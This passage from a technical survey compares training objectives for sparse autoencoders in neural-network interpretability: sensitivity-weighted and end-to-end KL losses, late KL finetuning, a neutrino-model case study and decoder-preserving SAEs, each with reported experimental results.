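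In the earlier two-output network, logit = 3a₁ + 0.1a₂. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.04 and 100. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives coordinates b₁ = a₁/0.2 and b₂ = a₂/10, so the logit becomes 0.6b₁ + b₂. Only one direction in these coordinates affects the logit, and the method drops the other. After the final stretch, the coordinate along the remaining direction is the logit, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses only variance, would keep both coordinates and rank a₂ far above a₁.

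Bushnaq and colleagues prove that any invertible linear change to the activations leads to the same basis, apart from reflections, unless the second matrix has repeated eigenvalues. This answers the objection that squared error depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Their derivation assumes that activations and gradients can be averaged separately and that layers are largely independent, and they acknowledge that these assumptions are strong.

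In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that uses gradients to the next layer instead of the final output. It works backwards from the last layer, so it ranks each layer's directions by their effect on directions that matter later. Using gradients to the final output gave similar results but took more compute.

In small networks, the local interaction basis removed directions as intended. Five transformers were trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Across the five middle layers, PCA kept around 14 directions that seemed to have no effect on the output, while the local interaction basis kept three such directions. The remaining directions were not clearly easier to interpret than PCA's. A good direction in this task should carry a single wave frequency, and the local interaction basis did better than PCA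 by this measure in only one of the five networks.

The results were better for small image classifiers that sorted pictures into ten categories of animals and vehicles. In each layer, the method found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. To test this role, the researchers set the activation along the direction to its average for the picture's true group, animal or vehicle, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent.

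The method largely failed in language models. The researchers could interpret the first four directions in GPT-2 small, which tracked a token's position in the text, but found a random selection of the others hard to interpret. PCA gave very similar results. With either method, they could remove 80 to 95 percent of the connections between directions in neighbouring layers before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight and noisy advantage. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, the new basis was consistently better than PCA on this measure, but its directions were no easier to interpret.

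In these language models, leaving out directions that later layers ignore was not enough to make the remaining ones clear. This null result weakens the argument that such omissions make a description easier to interpret. It does not directly test that argument for SAEs, because the interaction basis cannot have more directions than the activation has coordinates. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because of this restriction, and in their subjective judgement SAE features are easier to interpret. Sensitivity weighting could still help a large dictionary.

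### SAEs with an explicitly weighted loss

No SAE published since the start of 2025 appears to use a reconstruction loss with explicit Fisher or Jacobian weights. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) defines the same sensitivity matrix and contrasts it with the squared error that standard SAEs minimize, but leaves a training objective based on the matrix to future work.

Several methods with similar names or ingredients do not weight reconstruction error by downstream sensitivity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a reweighted reconstruction loss, but its weights are meant to recover features with a single meaning and do not depend on the later layers. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses Fisher information to choose an SAE's update steps. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, penalize the Jacobian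 between the latents before and after a network component, which makes the computation between them sparse.

The work required does not seem to explain the gap. With one matrix for all tokens, the experiment would need only a set of sampled gradients and a change of coordinates before ordinary SAE training. Olmo and colleagues' brief remark about instability is a reason to expect difficulties with a separate gradient for each token, but it is little evidence about a fixed, averaged matrix.

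## Training on the output itself

A researcher can account for each error's effect on the output without estimating weights, by splicing the SAE's reconstruction into the model and using the output KL as the training loss. Researchers call SAEs trained this way end-to-end, to distinguish them from local SAEs, which are trained on squared error at their own layer.

### One training step

Each training step runs the network twice on the same text, once unmodified and once with the SAE's reconstructions replacing the original activations at every token. The loss is the output KL plus a sparsity penalty. Its gradient passes back through the later layers to the SAE, but only the SAE's weights change, because a network that adapted to the SAE would no longer be the one under study. *ScopeSAE* (2026) classifies this as a change of training objective, not of architecture, so a researcher can combine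 it with any of the usual sparsity rules.

For small errors, end-to-end training amounts to weighting the reconstruction error by the sensitivity matrix G. If e is the reconstruction minus the activation, the KL divergence is about ½e′Ge, and its gradient with respect to the reconstruction is about Ge. Each token has its own G, but training doesn't require computing it. The KL averages over the whole vocabulary, which avoids the noise of sampling output tokens. Splicing in reconstructions at every position also includes the errors' effects on later tokens and the interactions between errors.

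Large errors behave differently from small ones. In the earlier two-output network, logit = 3a₁ + 0.1a₂, and the more likely output here has a probability of 0.99. The table compares the quadratic estimate for an error in a₁ with the exact output KL, in nats.

| Size of error in a₁ | Quadratic estimate | Exact KL, error upwards | Exact KL, error downwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.00041 | 0.00049 |
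| 1 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.178 | 0.050 | 1.554 |

A quadratic measure gives the same estimate for an upward error of 2 and a downward error of 2. The upward error makes a confident prediction slightly more confident, and its actual effect on the output is less than a third of the estimate. The downward error cuts the probability from 0.99 to 0.20, and its actual effect is almost nine times the estimate. In a deep network, the curvature of the later layers adds to the gap between the estimate and the actual effect, because G is computed from slopes at the original activation.

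End-to-end training uses the later layers' actual response to each reconstruction, so it avoids the weakness that Olmo and colleagues saw in gradients taken at the original activation.

### Three losses on GPT-2

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, halfway through its 12 layers. They compared three losses:

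Local: ‖x − x̂‖² + φ‖z‖₁

End-to-end: KL + φ‖z‖₁

End-to-end with downstream terms: KL + φ‖z‖₁ + β/(L − l) × Σ ‖x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x̂⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

All three losses include an L1 penalty, φ‖z‖₁. In the last loss, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation at a later layer k in the original run, and x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation at the same place after splicing. The sum covers the layers after the SAE's layer l, L is the total number of layers, and β sets the sum's weight in the loss.

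Each dictionary began with 46,080 latents, 60 per activation coordinate, and most SAEs trained on about 410 million tokens of web text. Braun and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, then picked one SAE of each of the three kinds so that their loss increases were similar. GPT-2's original loss on the test text was 3.139.

| | Local | End-to-end | With downstream terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
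| Latents in use | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Loss increase | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Average length of reconstruction, relative to the activation | 92% | 31% | 56% |
| Training time on one GPU | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min |

The local SAE needed about two and a half times as many active latents per token as the end-to-end SAE to preserve the network's predictions equally well. At equal L0, from 50 to 300, both kinds of end-to-end SAE raised the loss less than 45 percent as much as the local SAE did. The results were similar near the start and end of GPT-2, and in TinyStories-1M.

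Extra compute does not seem to explain the advantage. Doubling the training data for the local SAE or enlarging its dictionary by two thirds brought no noticeable improvement. Braun and colleagues also chose an SAE design to suit local training and used the same design for the others. However, the baseline was an SAE with an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs raise the loss less at the same squared error, so a comparison with TopK might have shown a smaller gap.

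End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. The ratio was highest for SAEs near the start of the network, where more layers come after the SAE.

### What the latents look like

Local training seems to use some latents for distinctions that matter little to the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues looked at a cluster of latents that respond to words such as "by" and "from". In the SAE trained with downstream terms, each latent responded to one of these words in many different contexts, whereas the local SAE had separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "posted by" and "directed by". Across the whole dictionary, the local SAE's latents were also closer in direction to their nearest neighbours than the other SAE's were, as expected if the local SAE had split broad features into narrow ones.

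The difference was reversed in a region of latents active mostly on the token that separates documents, where the SAE with downstream terms had 48 latents and the local SAE had two. That token signals that the network should disregard the preceding text, so finer distinctions there could plausibly help prediction, but Braun and colleagues did not test this.

In the interpretability test, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation of each latent from five pieces of text that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the latent's activity on other text. The scores covered about 200 latents per SAE at each of three layers. At similar L0, the local SAE and the one with downstream terms did equally well, with scores differing by 0.03 or less.

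When the SAEs had similar loss increases instead, the one with downstream terms scored 0.08 higher near the start of the network and 0.10 higher in the middle, with no clear difference near the end. Most of this advantage could come from sparsity, since the local SAE needed about twice as many active latents to reach the same loss. The result suggests that a researcher can get the better predictions without giving up interpretability by this measure. These comparisons did not include SAEs trained on the KL alone. In the g-SAE study, human judges rated end-to-end latents slightly less interpretable than the others.

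### The same output by another computation

A network can reach the same output in more than one way. Suppose a layer computes max(a₁, 0) and max(a₂, 0), and a later layer adds the results to get a logit. On some text the activation (a₁, a₂) is (2, 0), so the whole prediction comes through a₁. A reconstruction of (0, 2) gives the same logit and an output KL of zero, but anyone who studied it would wrongly conclude that the prediction came through a₂.

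Braun and colleagues raised this objection to their own method and found evidence for it. When they spliced each SAE into the model, the end-to-end and local SAEs increased the loss by almost the same amount, but the end-to-end SAE moved the activations at every later layer much further from the originals.

Part of the discrepancy is in length. The end-to-end reconstructions were on average 31 percent as long as the activations they replaced, so the error vectors must have averaged at least 69 percent of the activations' length. Near the end of the network, reconstructions were only 15 percent as long. This shrinking does little damage to the predictions because the network normalizes the residual stream before each layer, so a shorter vector pointing the same way gives the next layer the same input. However, the later layers' outputs keep roughly their usual size, so they make up a larger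 share of the residual stream than in the original run.

Shrinkage explains only part of the end-to-end SAEs' reconstruction error. When Braun and colleagues normalized the activations before comparing them, explained variance at later layers improved greatly, but the local SAE remained well ahead. The end-to-end reconstructions also pointed in less accurate directions. Some of the remaining gap comes from the end-to-end SAEs using far fewer latents, because the comparison held the loss increase fixed and let L0 vary.

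Two local SAEs trained with different random seeds learned similar directions, but two end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. Braun and colleagues infer that many different sets of latents can produce the same predictions by different routes through the network. If so, a researcher who trains only one end-to-end SAE cannot tell which of its latents reflect the network and which reflect the seed.

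Local SAEs can be unstable too. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training the same SAE twice on the same data can give different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan found this with TopK SAEs before they added a penalty on the strengths of the latents. Braun and colleagues' local SAEs had a similar penalty, which may be why they were stable. But their end-to-end SAEs had one too and still varied, which suggests that the KL loss caused the variation. The comparison covered only the latents' directions, so latents that point in different directions might still be active on the same text.

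This evidence also bears on whether training on the output is legitimate at all. Researchers had been using loss increase to judge SAEs, and according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues answer that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so training directly on measures of that performance is an advantage.

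The answer defends the goal, but it doesn't show that the measure stays reliable when SAEs are trained on it. A local SAE is trained only to reconstruct the activation, so a low loss increase suggests that the reconstruction preserves what the later layers need. An end-to-end SAE can achieve the same score with a vector a third as long as the original activation, one that leads to different activations in later layers. The KL is still a fair test of whether the predictions are intact, but after end-to-end training it is weaker evidence that the network computed them in the usual way. Comparing the later activations provides a separate check, which exposed the problem.

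### Reconstructing the later layers

Braun and colleagues add the downstream terms to penalize the SAE for swapping one route for another. In the example with a₁ and a₂, the next layer's activation is (2, 0) in the original run and (0, 2) after splicing, so a squared-error term at that layer adds 8 to the loss.

Adding the downstream terms mostly worked. In the later layers of GPT-2, the resulting SAE's errors were about as small as the local SAE's. Its latents were stable across seeds and much closer to the local SAE's than those from pure end-to-end training, although a separate group pointed in very different directions. The SAE kept nearly all the efficiency of pure end-to-end training.

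Braun and colleagues deliberately left the SAE's own layer out of the loss, so that the SAE could drop whatever has no function there. The reconstruction at that layer remained poor. Its length was 56 percent of the activation's in the middle of the network and 32 percent near the end. The directions that the SAE dropped near the end of GPT-2 included the one with the largest variance, and replacing the activation's component along it barely changed the output.

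The downstream terms also reintroduce plain squared error, which counts every direction at a later layer equally, whether or not subsequent layers use it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage the SAE to learn less important features. To balance these terms against the KL, Braun and colleagues set β at 2.5 for the early and middle layers and 0.05 near the end, and said they had not explored the choice much.

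The downstream terms penalize error in the activations leading up to the final prediction as well as in the prediction itself. An SAE that satisfies them describes more of the computation, but it has less freedom to put error where the output is insensitive to it. Satisfying these terms also does not show that each latent has a strong effect of its own, and perturbation experiments have found that end-to-end latents have less influence than their training would suggest.

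### A short finetune at the end

Training time understates the compute that end-to-end training needs when a laboratory wants many SAEs. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives the example of six SAEs at the middle layer of a model. Local training can run the model only up to that layer, collect the activations once, and use them for all six. The KL loss needs two forward runs and a backward run, which together take about four times as much compute as one forward run. Running the later layers doubles the compute, and repeating the work for each SAE multiplies it by six, so collecting the activations could take up to 48 times as much compute as in local training.

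End-to-end training also rules out shuffling activations, because computing the output KL requires them to stay in order within their original text. Researchers usually shuffle so that each batch mixes activations from many texts, which Lieberum and colleagues found improves local SAEs.

Braun and colleagues had suggested starting from a local SAE to save time. Karvonen tested a version of this idea by training on squared error for most of the run and adding the KL only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. The loss in this final stage was

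½ (MSE + α × KL), with α = MSE/KL

Karvonen recomputed α for every batch to keep the two terms equal in size. A fixed α would have been awkward to choose because the MSE was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL, depending on the model and layer.

The squared error here is measured at the SAE's own layer, which Braun and colleagues' loss did not include. It limits both the shrinkage and how far the reconstruction can drift. On Gemma-2-2B, finetuning on the KL alone preserved the model's predictions no better than finetuning on the KL and the squared error together, and it made the squared error much worse.

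Across the experiments, the finetune cut the loss increase from splicing by 20 to 50 percent. Karvonen also trained SAEs end to end, using KL plus MSE for all 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, the finetuned SAEs matched or beat the end-to-end SAEs at 40, 80 and 160 active latents per token. They also did so on Pythia-160M with 80 active latents, the only setting Karvonen tried on that model. Finetuning took about half as long as full end-to-end training. Karvonen estimates that the reduction could exceed 90 percent for larger models, or for laboratories that train several SAEs on the same activations.

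The method did worse than full end-to-end training at 20 active latents, where the finetuning had not converged. At 160 active latents, an SAE trained on squared error alone was already as good as the full end-to-end SAE or slightly better. This fits the theory, since weighting matters most when an SAE has few latents and must leave out a lot. It also means the large advantage Braun and colleagues reported does not hold for every modern SAE.

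Karvonen tried several other corrections to SAEs trained on squared error. One was a low-rank adapter, which changes a weight matrix only along a few directions. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the gain from full finetuning. A small linear correction to the SAE's output achieved about 60 percent of that gain, but adding it to an SAE that had already been finetuned helped little.

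Karvonen concludes that much of the harm done by these SAEs has a common source that is easy to correct. If so, SAEs trained on squared error learn mostly adequate latents but combine them with a simple error. This weakens Braun and colleagues' inference that a local SAE's higher loss must come from learning less important features. It does not refute that inference, because a small correction can repair the predictions without changing what most of the latents represent.

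### Benchmarks beyond the loss

SAEBench is a set of tests that score SAEs on tasks other than reconstruction. Sparse probing checks whether single latents can identify a given concept. Spurious correlation removal checks whether deleting chosen latents can remove a misleading association from a classifier. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the latents for one concept disables a classifier for that concept. RAVEL checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts about it.

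Karvonen finetuned SAEs from the benchmark's own collection for 15 million tokens and got mixed results:

- SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse at removing spurious correlations.
- TopK SAEs changed less, and less consistently. They improved on spurious correlations and targeted perturbation, and got worse on RAVEL and on a test of unlearning.

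SAEs trained on KL plus MSE from the start did notably worse on several of the tests than SAEs trained on squared error, although they preserved the model's predictions about as well as the finetuned ones. The missing shuffle may have contributed, but it cannot easily explain the gap on its own, because Karvonen trained all the SAEs in this comparison on data in the same order. Karvonen also suggests, as a limitation of the benchmark, that end-to-end SAEs may be more faithful to what the model computes, and that this computation may be harder to interpret than the concepts people think to test.

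The benchmark can't show which of these readings is correct. Most of its tests start from concepts chosen by people, so an SAE can lose points for merging two concepts that the model treats alike. Supporters of output-based training would expect some such losses. But they could explain almost any bad score this way, so the explanation needs evidence from a case where researchers know more about what the network should be using.

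Lower output error has a clearer benefit in circuit analysis, where researchers trace which latents produce a particular behaviour. They have to include the reconstruction error as a component, and Karvonen notes that it is often among the most influential ones. Any effect that passes through it is unexplained. Finetuning should make this component smaller, although Karvonen did not run a circuit analysis.

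### Looking for nameable mechanisms in a neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies PolarBERT, a transformer trained on simulated events from the IceCube detector. Researchers know a good deal about these inputs. IceCube records flashes of light in Antarctic ice, and physicists use them to work out which direction a neutrino came from. PolarBERT condenses each event into a single activation with 256 coordinates, and a small network called the direction head predicts the direction from this activation alone.

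An ordinary SAE with 1,024 latents reconstructed the activation very well, explaining 99.4 percent of the variance. Replacing the activation with this reconstruction moved the predicted direction by 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees when the average activation was used. One latent reliably picked out bright events with little noise, even after the researchers controlled for related quantities such as the number of light pulses. But the direction head hardly used this latent. Setting it to zero raised the error in the predicted direction by 0.03 degrees, about as much as zeroing unrelated latents did.

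Perhaps a dictionary trained on squared error was the wrong place to look for the head's mechanism. To find out, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four more dictionaries with the loss

angle between the original and spliced predictions + α × squared error

Two of the four dictionaries were trained only to preserve the predicted direction (α = 0), while the other two were also trained to reconstruct the activation. The researchers identified the latents in each dictionary whose removal changed the prediction, and tested those latents against a list of physical concepts, including brightness, noise, depth in the ice, the neutrino's direction and the shape of the event.

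| | Direction only | Direction only | With squared error | With squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that affected the prediction | 16 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Of these, latents that matched a tested concept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best score for detecting bright, clean events | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The last row gives the chance that the dictionary's best latent ranks a random bright, clean event above a random contrasting event, so guessing would score 0.5. Training on the output found influential latents, but nobody could say what any of them represented. The squared-error term brought back a latent for bright, clean events, but removing that latent still had no effect on the predicted direction.

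This is good evidence that matching an output does not by itself yield a mechanism that people can name. The different-computation objection is weaker here than in GPT-2, because the head's only input is the spliced activation and it has no long series of later layers. The concept list limits the conclusion, because the influential latents could represent a property of the events that the researchers did not test.

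The task is also extreme because a direction in the sky has only two degrees of freedom. For any one event, at least 254 of the 256 dimensions have no first-order effect on the prediction, so a dictionary trained only on that output can ignore almost all of the activation. A language model's predictions over tens of thousands of tokens constrain the reconstruction much more.

The researchers also computed an average sensitivity matrix for the direction head from its Jacobians on 8,000 events. A single direction accounted for 98 percent of the average sensitivity on separate test events and matched none of the named concepts. The influential latents from the dictionaries with a squared-error term aligned closely with the head's most sensitive directions (a cosine of about 0.8), so the gradient-based and output-based methods identified similar sensitive directions.

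The averaged matrix still described individual events poorly. For the median event, its leading direction captured none of the head's sensitivity, because the average came mostly from a minority of events to which the head responded strongly.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same frozen activations to predict how wrong the direction would be. This head did use the latent for bright, clean events. Zeroing the latent multiplied the sum of the predicted error and one degree by about 1.36, and the effect appeared in all four ordinary SAEs trained from different seeds. One averaged direction also described the error head well, capturing 77 percent of its sensitivity for the median event.

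The information the new head relied on was useful for selecting events. When the researchers kept only the 20 percent of events with the lowest predicted error, the median error in direction was 3.2 degrees. When they kept the brightest 20 percent, the best selection they could make from a single detector measurement, it was 20.2 degrees. Neither dictionary trained only on the predicted direction had a latent for bright, clean events, although a combination of their latents might still have been enough to recover the error.

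## The case for protecting what a separate reader could decode

In the neutrino experiment, training an SAE only to preserve the predicted direction did not penalize it for losing the information the error head needed. Supporters of the third view conclude that a description should keep whatever a separate reader could recover from the activations, whether or not the network's later layers use it. That reader might be a researcher's classifier, a second network or a safety monitor.

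### What a reader can recover

The information a reader can recover from an activation depends on the reader as well as the activation. An encrypted message contains full information about its subject, but nobody without the key can use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from this example and measures information relative to a limited class of readers. If the readers are linear predictors, the measure can reduce to R², the share of variance explained in regression.

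Interpretability researchers usually choose linear readers. The usual reason, given by Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, is that anything a linear readout can recover is also readily available to the next layer. However, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that a boundary linear in the underlying concepts can become nonlinear in the activations, and a loss that protects only linear readouts could miss it.

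Later layers may also fail to use information that is available to them. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their main task does not need. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed one property at a time from a language model's activations and measured the drop in word-prediction accuracy. Removing grammatical dependencies lowered accuracy by 87.0 percentage points, while removing named entities lowered it by only 10.8. These figures are hard to compare because the number of dimensions removed differed between properties. The paper still concludes that being able to decode a property from activations does not show that later layers use it.

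A supporter of sensitivity weighting would prefer to put error in properties the model doesn't use. On the third view, a reconstruction should preserve those properties anyway, and ordinary SAEs do seem to make some properties harder to decode. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that linear probes for harmful user intent did significantly worse on new kinds of jailbreak when trained on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations.

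### Comparing predictions instead of activations

Deshpande turned this view into a training loss. The result is the decoder-preserving SAE (DPSAE), where "decoder" is the neuroscientists' term for the readouts it protects, not the SAE's own decoder.

Take a group of n tokens and put their activations in a matrix X, one row per token. A task is a list y of n numbers, one for each token, such as 1 if the token is part of a name and 0 if not. Ridge regression finds the readout weights w that minimize the average squared prediction error plus a penalty λ‖w‖², which discourages large weights. The readout's predictions are then

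K_X y, where K_X = X(X′X + nλI)⁻¹X′

The matrix K_X is the ridge-prediction operator. It depends only on the activations, and it turns any task into the predictions of the best readout for that task. The reconstructions X̂ have an operator of their own, and the distortion of a task is the squared difference between the two sets of predictions:

‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖²

The measure assumes that the reader can refit its weights to the reconstructions, so each set of predictions comes from its own readout. This assumption makes the measure more lenient than the earlier limit on |w·e|, which applied to a readout with fixed weights.

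In the two-token case from the beginning, the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction A returns (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and reconstruction B returns (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). With λ = 0.5, the distortions are as follows.

| | Reconstruction A | Reconstruction B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Active latents per token | 1 | 1 |
| Distortion of the task (1, 0) | 0.037 | 0 |
| Distortion of the task (0, 1) | 0 | 0.037 |
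| Total distortion | 0.037 | 0.037 |

Squared error, sparsity and total distortion do not distinguish reconstruction A from reconstruction B, yet each reconstruction preserves a readout that the other changes. Deshpande proves that such a pair exists for every positive λ.

The measure counts any change in a prediction as distortion, even an improvement. On the task (1, 0), the readout from the original activations predicts 0.5 for the first token because the penalty keeps its weights small. The readout from A predicts 0.69, which is closer to the correct value of 1, but the change still adds to the distortion.

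### All tasks equally, or a chosen few

Deshpande averages the distortion over a set of tasks to get a single number for training. The simplest choice is to weight all possible tasks equally, which doesn't require specifying particular tasks.

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) designed the same distance in *GULP* to compare networks. It limits how far two networks' predictions can differ on any task of a given size, without selecting tasks by hand. Harvey and colleagues showed that its square is the average disagreement between the two networks' best readouts when all tasks count equally. The limit on any one task is loose because a small total disagreement could still fall mostly on that task.

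Deshpande proves what equal weighting does in a simplified setting, where a reconstruction may keep only a fixed number of directions and sparsity plays no part. Let σ² be the sum of the squared strengths of the group's activations along one of their principal directions. Dropping that direction costs σ² in squared error. In distortion it costs

(σ² / (σ² + nλ))²

The table gives both costs for three directions when nλ = 1.

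| σ² | Cost in squared error | Cost in distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The distortion penalty levels off at 1, because once a readout can easily recover a direction, extra variance there hardly improves the predictions. The strongest direction matters only about 1.5 times as much as the middle one under distortion, compared with 25 times under squared error. This would greatly reduce the influence of a direction like the one in Qwen that holds almost all the variance.

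In this setting, equal weighting still leaves the directions in the same order, so a method that can keep only one or two will keep the same ones under either measure. These are the strongest directions, which principal component analysis would also choose.

Declaring a set of tasks can change the order of the directions. If the tasks align with the principal directions, each direction's distortion is multiplied by the weight of its tasks. In the table, the weakest direction would outrank the middle one if its tasks had more than 16 times the weight of the middle one's tasks. Otherwise, if the tasks don't align with the principal directions, the best reconstruction may mix directions, and the simple ranking no longer applies.

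### Why squared error stays in the loss

A reconstruction can preserve the predictions of every refitted reader and still be useless to the network. Suppose it swaps the two coordinates, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and vice versa. Refitting a reader can swap its weights to match, which leaves its predictions unchanged. But the weights of the earlier network, with logit = 3a₁ + 0.1a₂, are fixed, so its logit on the first token falls from 3 to 0.1.

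Deshpande proves that the distortion is zero for all tasks exactly when the reconstruction is a rotation or reflection of the original activations, as Boix-Adserà and colleagues had shown for their distance. The DPSAE loss therefore combines the distortion with the squared error, to keep the reconstruction in the coordinates that the later layers use. The squared error is divided by the activations' total squared length, and the distortion by the original predictions' total squared length.

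A small squared error also limits the distortion, as long as the activation vectors are not too long and λ is not too small. The two measures therefore disagree mainly when an SAE's squared error is large.

### A test with declared tasks

Deshpande first tested declared tasks on artificial activations built from known sparse features. The protected tasks depended on some of the weaker features, which an SAE trained on squared error would tend to neglect. The test tasks were new combinations of those features.

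The DPSAE had lower distortion on the protected tasks than an ordinary SAE in all ten paired runs. Squared error did not get worse. Deshpande reports a 25.3 percent reduction in distortion. The median distortion was 0.1755 for the ordinary SAE and 0.1332 for the DPSAE, a reduction of 24.1 percent, so the reported figure may be the median of the reductions within each pair.

Naming the right tasks accounts for only part of this gain. As a control, Deshpande shuffled the declared targets so that they no longer matched the examples. The DPSAE had 14.1 percent lower distortion than this control. Taken with the overall gain, this implies that even shuffled targets reduced distortion by roughly 13 percent compared with an ordinary SAE. A DPSAE that weighted all tasks equally did slightly worse than the shuffled control. The version with declared tasks had 18.8 percent lower distortion than the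 equally weighted one.

### GPT-2 with every task weighted equally

For GPT-2 small, Deshpande declared no tasks. The training procedure assigns random target numbers to the tokens in a group, so it needs no labels. It fits one readout to predict these targets from the original activations and another to predict them from the reconstructions, then penalizes the difference between their predictions. This added 21.3 percent to the time per SAE training step, excluding the time to run GPT-2.

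The comparison used three pairs of SAEs, each SAE with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token. They were trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the network, over 100 million tokens. On new text, the DPSAEs had 10.6 to 11.4 percent less distortion than the ordinary SAEs and very slightly lower squared error. A heavier penalty in other runs cut the distortion by about 24 percent but raised the squared error by about 7 percent.

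The DPSAE had clearly lower distortion than the ordinary SAE on 67 to 69 percent of random tasks. The ordinary SAE did clearly better on 9 to 10 percent, and the rest showed no clear difference.

A fixed change of coordinates might achieve the same result more simply, but the experiments don't settle this. Whitening increased the distortion by about 12 percent, and a fixed weighting based on the cost formula above changed it by less than 1 percent. Neither was tested at the same squared error as a DPSAE. Deshpande also tried five stronger versions of the fixed weighting, but none fell within the range needed for a fair comparison.

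### What happened to the network's own behaviour

The DPSAE preserved readouts without worsening GPT-2's average predictions more than an ordinary SAE did. Deshpande spliced each SAE into the network and required in advance that the DPSAE's output KL be at most 1 percent higher than the ordinary SAE's. It was 1.0 to 2.6 percent lower in all three pairs.

The DPSAEs did worse than ordinary SAEs on indirect-object identification, a standard test in which the model completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to". With no SAE spliced in, GPT-2 chose the right name on 99.7 percent of the test sentences. Accuracy was consistently lower with the DPSAE spliced in than with the ordinary SAE, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. This loss did not show up in the average output KL because the average covers all kinds of text, while the task depends on one particular mechanism.

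### No gain on labelled concepts

The 11 percent figure is an average over arbitrary lists of numbers, most of which don't correspond to anything that anyone would want to read. Deshpande therefore also tested real concepts, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The questions include whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one statement follows from another. For each dataset, a probe receives only the few latents whose average strength differs most between the two answers.

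Deshpande ran this test on a single pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M. With five latents per probe, the DPSAE scored 0.004 lower than the ordinary SAE, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. It scored higher on 29 of the 60 groups of related datasets. One pair is not enough to show that the DPSAE is worse, but the result shows no sign of the hoped-for benefit.

Part of the explanation could be that readouts and latents differ. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) points out that in a simple linear autoencoder, rotating the latents leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The rotation may spread one concept over many latents, so a probe limited to a few of them can lose a great deal, while a probe that sees them all loses nothing.

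That cannot be the whole explanation, because probes with access to the full reconstruction, or to all the latents, did not improve either. This is a more serious problem for equal weighting, since the loss is supposed to protect full readouts. The ordinary SAE may already preserve most of these concepts well, or the concepts may make up too small a part of all possible tasks to benefit noticeably.

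### Does ignoring insensitive directions hurt readouts?

The third view would matter less in practice if the directions that barely affect later layers contained little that anyone wanted to read. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, report evidence for this from Gemma-2-2B. They averaged the Jacobian from a middle or late layer to the final layer over 1,000 pieces of text, then removed from the activations the directions with the least average effect. After the removal, probes limited to a few coordinates did better on 36 standard classification tasks, even when only a third of the 2,304 directions remained. On the 113 datasets, they did about as well as before or slightly better.

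Two details weaken this as evidence against the third view. The probes used at most 32 coordinates, so the result shows that the information became easier to find, but a probe using every coordinate might still have done worse. The network was also using the removed directions. Removing 768 of them increased the loss by 5 to 8 percent of the increase from zeroing the whole activation, compared with 1 to 3 percent for an SAE trained on the full activations. Averaging a Jacobian can cancel positive and negative effects, and Noroozi and colleagues acknowledge that a direction with little average effect may matter in particular contexts. A better test would remove directions shown to have no effect on the network's output and then fit unrestricted probes.

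### Who names the tasks

Squared error requires no decision about what matters, and output weighting uses the network's own predictions to decide. The third view has no such default, so someone has to either choose which tasks to protect or spread the protection over every possible task, which leaves very little for each.

Naming the tasks that compressed data must serve can greatly reduce the number of bits needed. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) designed a single image compressor to serve every task whose answer stays the same under a chosen set of changes to the image. On ImageNet, it used less than a thousandth of the bits that JPEG did, with no loss of classification accuracy. Their approach is a compromise between naming individual tasks and naming none, because the designer only specifies which differences between images never matter.

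The distortion term covers only the tasks on the declared list, so only the squared-error term protects the readouts for other tasks. The third view's objection to output weighting also applies here, with the researcher's list in place of the network's predictions.

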